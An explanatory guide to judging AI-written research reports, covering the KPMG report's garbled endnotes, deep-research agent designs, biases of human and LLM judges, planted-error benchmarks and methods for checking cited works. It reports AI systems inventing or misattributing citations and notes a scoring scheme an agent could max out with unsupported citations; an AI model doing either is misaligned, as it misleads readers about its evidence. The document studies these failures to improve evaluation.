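# How to evaluate AI-written research reports for substance rather than polish

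## What an AI research report is and how it can fail

An AI research report is a long document with citations that an AI system writes to answer a question. Systems built for this work, called deep-research agents, repeatedly search the web or the scholarly literature and read what they find before writing. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* (2026), the documentation for one such product, recommends it for market analysis, due diligence and literature reviews. Anyone who relies on these reports or tests the systems has to check whether the reports are correct, well sourced and complete. Polished prose is little help in judging this, because current language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts right.

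### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. The report contained results from the firm's long-running study of customer experience. It also included short case studies, with 45 endnotes, of organisations in many countries that were supposedly using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. KPMG removed the report from some of its websites on 11 June 2026, about seven and a half months after the publication date of 28 October given in *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

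The errors came to light through GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (2026), an investigation by a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations. GPTZero found that only five of the 45 endnotes accurately identified a real source. Another 28 led to a real source but had a paraphrased title, a wrong author or some other invented detail, and 12 were too vague to trace. The investigators then compared the sources they had found with the case studies. A count of their two sets of verdicts gives this picture:

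| State of the endnote | Source supports the case study | Supports it partly | Does not support it | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered or invented details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

An accurate endnote therefore did not guarantee that the source supported the claim, and eleven of the garbled endnotes led to sources that did support the text. Some claims differed greatly from their sources. KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents for real-time analytics, with details about smart appliances and electric cars. The closest source was a press release about Verbund's venture capital arm investing in a Swedish start-up, and it mentioned none of those things. Another claim was that the railway company JR East used AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but its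 apparent source was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and its verdicts involve judgement. The endnotes gave no web addresses, so the investigators had to guess which page KPMG meant, and they did not try to verify every claim. They marked one source down to partial support only because it was of poor quality, which is a different fault from failing to support the claim. But the central finding does not rest on their word alone, because the Financial Times verified the errors and asked the organisations concerned about several of the claims. Its article was republished as Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* (2026). The bank UBS called the passage about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said the claim about its services was "not accurate", and Transport for London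 described the one about its network as "misleading".

How KPMG produced the text is less certain. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents, and that the tool supplied them too readily. Its main evidence is that the errors follow a regular pattern, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase title after title. KPMG told the Financial Times that it had taken the report down while it investigated, and the AI Incident Database lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. In a similar case where the use of AI is on record, Deloitte replaced a report for the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent works and invented quotations attributed to a judge (Fortune, 2025).

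Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated KPMG's findings before the firm withdrew them. KPMG cited only "KPMG research" for one of these findings, that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. In the firm's own survey of chief executives, released the same month, the figure was 71% for what looks like the same question.

### How a deep-research agent works

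A chatbot without a search tool writes a list of references the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely words from patterns in its training data. It may recall a famous paper correctly, but for an obscure one it may combine a plausible author, title and year, because no step looks the paper up. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches passages that resemble the question and the model then answers from them. In its standard form, the search follows a fixed procedure, so the model cannot search again if the passages lack something it needs.

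A deep-research agent decides for itself what to search for next. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent's work into four parts: planning queries, acquiring information, managing a memory of what it has found, and generating the answer. Products differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as converging on one loop, in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads, updates its notes and finally writes.

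*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one such design in detail. Suppose a user asks whether 20 mph speed limits in towns reduce road injuries.

1. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, splits the question into tasks. One might be to find injury figures from before and after the change, another to find out whether drivers slowed down. Each task has a search query and a note on what to look for.
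2. Several reader agents go through the retrieved documents in parallel and copy out relevant snippets. Each snippet carries an identifier computed from the web address of its source.
3. An aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a short report, removing duplicates and pointing out conflicts.
4. The orchestrator compares the short reports with the question. It issues new tasks if something is missing, and stops when it has enough or has used up its budget.
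5. A writer agent combines the short reports into the final text and turns the identifiers into a bibliography.

The identifier passes through this chain unchanged, but the wording may change three times, as the reader extracts a sentence from the page, the aggregator condenses it and the writer fits it into a paragraph. "Injuries fell in three of the five towns" can become "injuries fell", with a correct link still attached.

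Anthropic's system instead adds citations after the report is written. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory, because it would otherwise lose the plan once the text it is working with grows too long. The lead agent sends out subagents to search and uses their findings to decide whether more research is needed. A separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. This gives the sources a second look, but because the agent is looking for support for sentences already written, it may accept a page that is only loosely related.

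Either way, an agent that has fetched pages has real addresses to cite, so wholly invented works should be less common than when a chatbot cites from memory. Misreading and overstatement remain possible at each of the many steps. Google estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches, or up to 160 with its more thorough version, and that most tasks finish within 20 minutes. The user sees only part of this. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* (2026) says that users can edit the research plan, follow the progress and interrupt it, and that they then receive a structured report with citations or links they can check.

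### What to ask of a report

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check on its own. A reference is an entry that identifies a cited work by bibliographic details or web address. A citation is the link between one claim and one reference, so a report with 20 references can have 60 citations. The questions below start with the single reference and end with the report as a whole, using invented examples from a report on 20 mph limits.

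| Question | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | The report cites "Harlow and Denning (2021)" on child pedestrians, and nobody ever wrote such a paper. |
| Can it be opened? | The report cites a city's evaluation at a web address that leads to an error page. |
| Is it on the topic? | For a claim about 20 mph limits in towns, the report cites a study of speed cameras on motorways. |
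| Does it support the claim? | The report gives 40% as the fall in injuries, but in the cited study 40% is the fall in speeding. |
| Is the claim true? | The report accurately repeats a council's injury figure, which the council had miscounted. |
| Is anything important missing? | The report describes four small studies that found a benefit and omits the largest study, which found none. |
| Do the parts add up to a justified conclusion? | The report credits the limits with a fall in injuries in five towns, though injuries fell just as far in towns without them. |

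A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. The KPMG endnotes show why the definition needs to be this strict. GPTZero counts real sources as hallucinations when their titles or authors have been changed more than human carelessness would plausibly explain, so most of the endnotes it faulted were distorted rather than fabricated. Being unable to open a source is even weaker evidence of fabrication, because web pages move and publishers charge for access. GPTZero excludes dead links from its definition because people produce them too.

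A source supports a claim when its text is enough to back the claim. A citation is misattributed when the cited work is real but does not say what the report attributes to it. This can happen even when the source is on the right topic, sometimes because of a single word. KPMG's case study of the Dutch telecoms company KPN seems to have rested on a page that mentions "agents", so the citation would have passed a keyword search, but the agents on that page are human.

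A claim can be false even when its source fully supports it, because the source may be wrong. A true claim may also have a citation that doesn't support it. Claims without citations need checking too. KPMG wrote, in a passage without endnotes, that the airline Emirates had a mobile chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot assistant and cannot alter bookings.

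Checking individual citations cannot answer the last two questions in the table, which concern coverage and synthesis. Coverage is how much of what a good answer should contain appears in the report, so judging it requires knowledge of material outside the report. Synthesis is the conclusions the report draws from several sources together, including how it handles conflicts between them. Even if all 45 of KPMG's endnotes had been perfect, its case studies would still have covered only successes. Readers could not have learned from them how many companies had tried AI agents and given up, which they would need to know to judge how well the technology works.

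### Polish, substance and scores

Polish here means fluency, clear structure, length, a confident tone and the number of citations. Substance is how well a report answers the questions in the table. Companies sell both together. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), which introduced a new version of Google's agent, promised "fully cited" analyses with built-in charts and infographics, as well as more sources and a more careful weighing of conflicting evidence. A buyer can confirm the charts at a glance, but has to go back to the evidence to confirm that the agent weighed it well.

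Polish is useful because headings help readers find the part that matters, plain sentences make mistakes easier to spot, and even a bad citation gives a checker somewhere to start. But a report can be polished without having substance. In a person's work the two tend to go together, since someone who has written forty pages with 45 endnotes has usually read something. A language model can produce the pages and endnotes without doing the reading, so readers can't infer substance from polish in its reports.

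The same difficulty affects automatic testing. Reading long reports is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores, compares or checks reports. The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria, often weighted. Anthropic gave its judge five criteria: whether the claims match the sources, whether the citations match the sources, whether the report covers everything the user asked for, whether it relies on good sources, and whether the agent used its tools sensibly. None of these covers whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. It was human testers who noticed that early versions of the agent preferred content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, to more authoritative sources such as academic papers.

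A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems. Câmara and colleagues used one with 109 computer science questions. PhD-level experts had written each question, along with a rubric of essential and desirable points for the answer to contain. An LLM judge scored each point from 0 to 10, and these scores made up 60% of the final score. The rest came from whether the answer suited its intended audience (10%), the share of claims with a citation (20%), and the share of citations with a word-for-word excerpt (10%).

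The average score on the 50 test questions rose from 0.513 to 0.705 with automatic tuning of the agents' instructions. The same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the reports, revised the instructions and judged the results, and the researchers caution that such a judge may favour wordy answers or answers in a style like its own. Some of the gain may well be in substance, since the expert rubrics carry the most weight. But the two citation measures, which together make up 30% of the score, count citations and excerpts without checking whether the source supports the claim, so an agent could earn the full 30% even if every citation were misattributed.

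## Why an overall impression is a poor test

The easiest way to evaluate research reports is to show a person or a model two of them and ask which is better, or to ask for one overall mark per report. The evaluator can do either without opening a single source. The result measures whichever features of a report sway the evaluator. Researchers have looked for these features in thousands of votes by human readers. For LLM judges, they have also built tests in which they know beforehand that one version of a report is worse.

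### What sways human readers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected votes from the public through a website. Visitors typed in a question, received answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. Between March and May 2025, the site gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

To find out what went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. Their version adds measurable features of the answers, such as length:

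log-odds that A wins = (rating of A's model − rating of B's model) + β × (A's feature − B's feature)

The coefficient β measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, after allowing for the general strength of the two models. A β of zero means no association. Length had a β of 0.334 and the number of citations had a β of 0.209. An answer with a one-unit advantage in length, on the study's normalised scale, would win an otherwise even contest about 58% of the time.

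The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into pairs of a claim and a cited page, read the page, and labelled it as supporting, contradictory or irrelevant. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (β = 0.27) as supporting ones (β = 0.29), and contradictory citations had no significant effect.

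These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be fuller or more accurate in ways that voters noticed. For some of the "irrelevant" pages, the claim went only slightly beyond what the page said, and nobody could spot that without reading the page closely. Voters also tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia, which is sensible if, as the researchers suggest, its articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news. But the effect of citation count was largest for requests for analysis, which are the closest thing in the data to a research report. Those answers averaged only 393 words, and readers seem unlikely to check a larger share of the citations in a report many times as long.

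An older study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), compared readers' impressions of answers with how well the citations supported them. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang sent 1,450 questions to four services that answered with links to web pages. Annotators rated each answer for fluency and usefulness, then opened the cited pages to measure citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, and recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations.

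| Service (early 2023) | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The service with the worst citations was rated the most useful, and the one with the highest citation precision was rated the least useful. The correlation between usefulness and precision was −0.96, but it rests on four services, all long out of date. YouChat's result is more telling, because its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine and the annotators' impression of its answers did not reflect this.

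A well-cited answer may also deserve low marks. Liu and colleagues found that the services often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which makes a citation accurate but doesn't make the answer relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations supported the answer but the answer was of little use. Usefulness and citation support therefore need separate ratings.

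Length may influence even specialists' overall judgments. *OpenScholar* (Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that answers scientific questions from retrieved papers, and had experts compare its answers with ones written by people. The experts preferred the system's answers in more than half of the cases, mainly because they covered more, but these answers were also 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as the human ones, depending on the underlying model. To test the effect of length, the researchers used the GPT-4o version to produce shorter answers, averaging about 333 words, close to the human average. The experts preferred these or rated them equal for 75% of the questions. This figure includes ties, so it can't be compared directly with the first result, but it suggests that length was not the whole explanation.

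The experts also often commented that both the shortened answers and the human ones would be better with more detail. Longer answers can cover more, so it is partly reasonable to prefer them. But a vote for the longer answer does not show whether the extra detail was correct, or whether the voter checked it.

### Planting an error

Another weakness of votes is that nobody can tell whether an evaluator missed an error without knowing where the errors are. Wang, He and colleagues avoided this problem in *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) by inserting the errors themselves. Their benchmark, REFLECT, tests LLM judges on pairs of texts that differ in one place.

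1. The researchers drew up a list of 17 kinds of failure. Seven occur in the final report, for example a citation that does not support its claim. The other ten occur in the research trace, which is the record of the agent's reasoning, its searches and what came back. Four of those are failures of reasoning and six are failures in using tools such as a search engine.
2. They took reports and traces from strong agents, picked a spot in each, and checked that the spot did not already contain the failure they wanted to plant. The rest of the text could have other faults, since these would be the same in both versions.
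3. A language model rewrote only that spot, introducing the failure while keeping the text fluent.
4. Automatic filters threw out unusable pairs. Two annotators then confirmed that the altered version contained the intended failure, that the original did not, and that the edit had done no other serious damage.
5. A judge scored the two versions separately. It passed only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

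This produced 472 cases: 200 reports, 132 traces with a failure in tool use and 140 with a failure in reasoning.

The edits are small. In a report on dividing money between investments, the editing model swapped two citation numbers, so each claim pointed to the other's source. In a report on enriching crops with selenium, it changed "selenate" to "selenite", which is a different compound. In advice on routing vehicles through traffic, it swapped the methods recommended for two traffic conditions. None of these edits noticeably changes the length, layout, fluency or number of citations, so a judge that goes by those features will give the original and the edited version the same score.

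Wang and colleagues tested 14 judges this way. The table gives the best result for each kind of case, with three well-known models for comparison.

| Where the failure is | Best judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 38.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Tool use | 54.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 50.8% | 53.0% | 28.0% |
| Reasoning | 45.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) | 37.1% | 19.3% | 24.1% |

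The chance level for these numbers can be below 50%, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gives both versions the same score in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest will pass 20% of the time, even though it doesn't favour the flawed version. Ties are easy to produce because, under one of the prompts for traces, the judge gives whole-number marks from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and these are averaged. A planted error has no effect unless it lowers at least one mark by a full point. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, passed none of the 140 reasoning cases. Random guessing without ties would have passed about 70, so its failures were almost certainly ties. A low score may therefore mean that the judge's marks are insensitive to the error rather than that the judge prefers bad work.

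Whether insensitivity matters depends on the error. One of the planted failures is writing "admit" for "admits", and a judge could reasonably give the same overall mark despite it. Faithfulness failures (unsupported citations, missing evidence and invented facts) are more serious, and the best judge passed only 51.8% of those cases. Any of these judges would often have marked a report with a fabricated finding no lower overall than the same report without it. Newer judges may well do better, but a tester would have to check that with planted errors of this kind.

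Wang and colleagues also tried showing the judge the text in pieces. They call this fine-grained judging, as opposed to holistic judging of the whole text at once. They ran both methods with and without a rubric on four of the judges. These are the results on reports:

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Passages, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Passages, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 25.4% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
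| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 37.6% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 34.8% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 23.2% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Dividing the report into passages raised GPT-5.4's score by 2.8 points and adding a rubric raised it by 6.0, but doing both raised it by 23.3. With the rubric, GPT-5.4 scored 38.0% when judging the whole report and 55.3% when judging passages. For reasoning traces, however, judging step by step raised its score from 22.9% to 56.4% without a rubric, and adding one made no real difference.

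The gain probably arises because one bad sentence affects the mark for a single paragraph much more than the mark for twenty pages. Some failures were easier to see in the whole text, such as a report drifting away from the question, since each paragraph may look reasonable by itself.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of the gain. In the test, a fine-grained judge is given the altered passage, whereas someone with a real report does not know where the error is and must have every passage scored. The test also only compares the original's score with the altered version's, so it does not measure how often a judge would mark down a passage with nothing wrong in it. Over a long report, even a modest rate of false alarms would produce many of them.

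### Comparing whole reports

Two real reports on the same question differ in hundreds of places, and one can be better in some and worse in others. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested judges on this harder task with 331 comparisons: 160 between two reports, 138 between three and 33 between four. The researchers kept only groups whose reports were within 10% of each other in length, not counting web addresses, so that judges couldn't succeed or fail on length alone.

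The test covered two main kinds of judge. General LLM judges read the reports and write out a verdict. Reward models are smaller systems that learn from people's preferences to give any text a single score, which developers usually use to train another model. Most of the reward models in the test were trained on ordinary chatbot answers, and none were trained on research reports.

| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Best of four | Exact order of four |
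|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Skywork 8B (reward model) | 68.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (reward model) | 66.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |

The best LLM judge averaged 78.9% across all the tasks, and the best reward model averaged 63.8%. All seven of the large general models beat every reward model, although the weakest of them beat the best reward model by less than a point. A small LLM trained specifically as an evaluator scored 36.4%, far below most reward models, so writing out a verdict is not enough to make a model a good judge.

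Accuracy falls steeply when a judge has to rank four reports. Part of the fall is expected because guessing is also less accurate with four reports, as the row for random choice shows. There were also only 33 groups of four, so a single group changes the score by three percentage points. But GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports 92% of the time and the best of four only 58% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. A judge's accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will pick the best of several drafts, which is a common use of such scores.

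The researchers also examined 52 wrong verdicts by three LLM judges, drawn from 20 hard cases, and sorted them by cause:

- In 63.5%, the judge decided on qualities that the benchmark's rubric did not ask about.
- In 7.7%, the judge lacked knowledge. Two reports on Chinese box-office records gave the takings of the film *Ne Zha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is a hundred million, but Qwen3 read it as a billion and called the figure fabricated. It made this complaint about only one of the two reports.
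- In another 7.7%, the judge overlooked missing or invented sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a report with no references over one with 40, praising specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction" while acknowledging that the citations might not be real.
- In a further 7.7%, structure or length won. DeepSeek-V3 rejected a concise report that cited the official specification of a piece of software. It preferred one four times as long, because of its diagrams, code samples and headings.
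- The remaining 13.5% were verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash with no reasoning to analyse.

Each of the 7.7% groups consists of four verdicts, enough to show that these errors happen but too few to estimate reliably how often. The last example also breaks the 10% limit on differences in length, so the matching was not perfect. Removing the web addresses from the reports hardly changed the LLM judges' accuracy, so links alone do not seem to bias their verdicts much.

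The largest group is hard to interpret because of how its "right" answers were chosen. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, scored the reports using detailed rubrics. PhD holders and students then compared the reports and discarded cases where they disagreed with each other or where their view completely contradicted the scores. The judges being tested did not have the rubrics. One question was about whether to improve small language models by training them directly through trial and error or by having them imitate a larger model. Its rubric gave the most weight to explaining why imitation works better. The winning report covered 10 of the rubric's 18 weighted points, and the losing report covered 6. But the winner's 21 references were repeatedly to the same two sources, while the loser cited 32 different sources, including recent papers with measured results. All three tested judges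 chose the losing report, and many human readers might too.

The benchmark therefore mostly measures agreement with two other LLM judges that were given a rubric. The researchers point out that neither judge is among the models they tested. But Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same family as one of the judges, and GPT-4.1 helped score some of the reports early on. Some of these two models' success could come from scoring tendencies they share with the judges. Most of the tested models also date from 2025, although the benchmark appeared late in 2026.

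Human scores avoid this circularity. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLM judges with human assessments of several kinds of long text, including two collections of research reports. The first contains 200 plain-text reports in Chinese, which experts scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and faithfulness to the instructions. The second contains 640 documents in Chinese and English, with their tables, figures and layout intact, which annotators scored for logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias. The researchers converted both human and machine scores into verdicts on which of two reports was better, then counted how often the verdicts matched. The figures below are averages over the eight judges.

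| What the judge received besides the report | Plain-text reports | Formatted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and basic instructions | 54.8% | 41.8% |
| A rubric | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| A reference text to compare with | 62.7% | 42.1% |
| Both | 70.3% | 46.6% |

Without a rubric, the judges' overall impressions of the plain-text reports had little relation to the experts' opinions. A judge got credit for a tie only if the human scores also tied, so some of the disagreements were small. The second column is weaker evidence about substance because the annotators did not check facts in detail, so a judge could have matched their scores perfectly and still accepted false claims.

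One of Chen and colleagues' cases shows how a judge can give a high score to a long report that barely addresses the question. A user asked how to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Most of it explained how to set up electric fields in general, and only a few sentences dealt with the uncertain orientation, which was what made the question hard. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. However, length by itself did not have a consistent effect on how well judges agreed with people. Agreement fell as the formatted documents got longer, but for the plain-text reports it was highest in the second-shortest quarter.

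### Choosing how to judge

An LLM judge can compare reports or score them one at a time. Comparison is much more accurate for finding the better of two reports. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, it beat separate scoring by an average of 24.8 percentage points on pairs. Qwen3-235B Instruct identified the better report 52.5% of the time when it scored them separately and 81.3% when it saw both. Judges scoring reports separately gave most of them an 80 or an 85, so many pairs of unequal quality tied. REFLECT's separate scores have the same weakness.

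When a judge compares two reports, their order can decide the result. Chen and colleagues had judges compare medical reviews, then swapped the order of each pair and had them compare again. The share of second verdicts that contradicted the first ranged from 21.1% for a version of Qwen3-32B to 55.6% for GPT-5.2. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and treat a verdict that flips as undecided. This doubles the number of comparisons, but without it a tester can't tell a judgement about quality from a bias towards the first report.

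A comparison also can't show whether the winner is good enough to use. If KPMG had compared its report with another full of misdescribed case studies, one of them would still have won. To decide about a single report, the judge needs specific things to check, and it makes sense to check them passage by passage. The judge still needs to read the whole report separately for relevance and organisation. To find errors of fact or citation, it also needs the sources. Without them, it can catch a swapped citation only when the source's title looks wrong for the claim.

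A rubric is usually worth having for finished reports. It helped all four judges that Wang and colleagues tested and raised agreement with experts by 16 points on Chen and colleagues' plain-text reports. For research traces, it sometimes made weaker judges worse, apparently because they had to follow a long record and give several marks at once. A rubric also determines what the judge will ignore, as the question about small language models showed. Before relying on the scores, a tester should read some of the losing reports to see whether they lost for reasons that matter to the people who will use the reports.

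## Checking that the cited works exist

References are the easiest part of a report to check, because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The model may have invented the work, but the reference may also contain a typo or point to a thesis that no database lists. One audit that treated failed searches as evidence of fabrication estimated a fabrication rate more than a hundred times too high.

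### The procedure

The author of that audit later repeated it with a much more careful method. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. Adapted to a research report, the procedure is:

1. Extract each reference and split it into title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and any identifier or web address. Work from the original file if possible, because text copied out of a PDF can lose spaces or break identifiers.
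2. Resolve the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code registered for that article. Compare the title registered under the code with the cited title, since a working DOI may belong to a different paper. Papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, have their own identifiers. Authors sometimes rename these papers, so compare the title of the first version too.
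3. If the identifier is missing or doesn't settle the matter, search for the title in several bibliographic databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. None of them covers everything.
4. Compare the title, authors, year and venue with the best match. İlter's program accepted a title that was at least 85% similar, letter by letter, and set aside those between 50% and 85% as partial matches.
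5. Record "not found" separately from "not checked". If a database refuses the query or times out, the checker has learned nothing about the reference.
6. Have a person examine everything that remains, using publishers' websites, the authors' publication lists and the contents pages of the venue.

The last step can settle cases that database searches can't. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, could not find a paper supposedly presented at a 2021 conference on operating systems, so they checked the complete proceedings and confirmed that it wasn't there. They also found that Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an entry there does not always prove that a work exists. One such entry was for an article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers cited it, but the volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal, and the article wasn't in the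 journal's archive.

Web pages need a different test. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested each cited address and looked for any that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there was no copy, they classified the address as invented. They left out pages that blocked their program, since 99.7% of those were live when they tried a real browser.

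### What a failed search can mean

| What is wrong | What the checker sees | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | No match, or only loosely similar titles | Repeated searches fail, and the venue's own contents list has no such work |
| The work is real but some details are wrong | A similar title, or the right title with other authors or another year | One real work clearly fits most of the reference |
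| The link is dead | An error page | An archived copy, or the same page at a new address |
| The databases do not list the work | No match | The work is on the website of its publisher, author or university |

Some references fall between the first two rows. One survey in İlter's audit cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with the correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checked only that the identifier resolved would have accepted it. İlter calls such references chimeric. Their parts are plausible and some come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that doesn't exist, so İlter counted them as fabricated.

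Other researchers define fabricated references differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably false details and repeated manual searches have failed to find it. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition, labelling a reference fake if any one of its main details is inconsistent with the record. A reference with the wrong year could count as fabricated in one study but not in the other, so a published rate means little without the study's definition.

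### References from memory

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. They collected 331,809 usable references and counted a reference as invalid if no real title was at least 90% similar to its title. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan model. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A manual check of 400 references marked invalid confirmed that 392 were invalid.

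*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested 10 models in four disciplines and collected 69,557 references. Each reference got a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the best database match, with the title weighted 60% and the authors and year 20% each. The main results count every reference below 80 as hallucinated, but the paper also gives results for a threshold of 65.

| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
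|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The second column is probably closer to the share of works that don't exist. When Naser had a language model with web search look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 to be real. More than half of the references that the stricter threshold labels as hallucinated are in this range, so most of them are probably real papers with garbled details.

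The rates vary because a model working from memory can reproduce only what its training data repeated often enough. At Naser's stricter threshold, the rate was 26.6% for artificial intelligence and language processing, which have a large free literature online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. Even within computer science, Xu and colleagues found average rates ranging from 29% for language processing to 80% for digital libraries. Publication year matters for the same reason. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, which most of the models could hardly have seen in training.

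The wording of the request determines which part of its memory a model has to draw on. In Naser's test, asking for "recent and influential" works instead of "seminal and foundational" ones raised the rate by 19 percentage points, and the rate rose in all ten models. When the prompts asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained any. In Xu and colleagues' test, Grok 4 Fast got every reference on artificial intelligence wrong, mostly because it had combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

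A newer model isn't necessarily better. Between two generations of OpenAI's small models, Naser's stricter rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4%, but between two generations of Anthropic's Haiku it rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. The GPT-5 models also gave only about half as many references as most of the others, so some of their advantage may come from stopping when they could no longer produce real references. GPT-5 had a rate of 51% in one study, and its smaller version had a rate of 11% in the other. The rate depends on the prompt, the field and the matching rule as well as the model, so it can't be carried over to a different product or task.

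Naser also found a way to screen references without looking them up. Real works tend to come up again when someone repeats the question, while invented ones change from one answer to the next. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave matched a real work at the stricter threshold, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. Screening this way also discards genuine but little-known papers, which are often the ones a literature review needs most.

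### References from search

A search tool prevents invented references only if the report takes its references from the records the search found. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the models still wrote the references themselves, and turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on the rate of invalid references.

Academic search tools can supply the citation details themselves instead of leaving that to the model. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains one common design, in which the system labels each record it retrieves, for example R1 or R2, and the model cites sources only by those labels. Ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record and fills in the title, authors and link from the database. If a label doesn't match, the model has to try again.

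In 2026 Tay ran a small, informal test of 100 references from two such tools, 50 from Consensus and 50 from Undermind, using a commonly available checking service. The service confidently matched 93, of which 14 had minor errors such as a wrong year or a preprint listed as a journal article. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up and found that all seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, some had changed title between versions, and one title had lost a word ("Cite Unseen" became "Unseen"). With no invented references in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below the rates for models working from memory.

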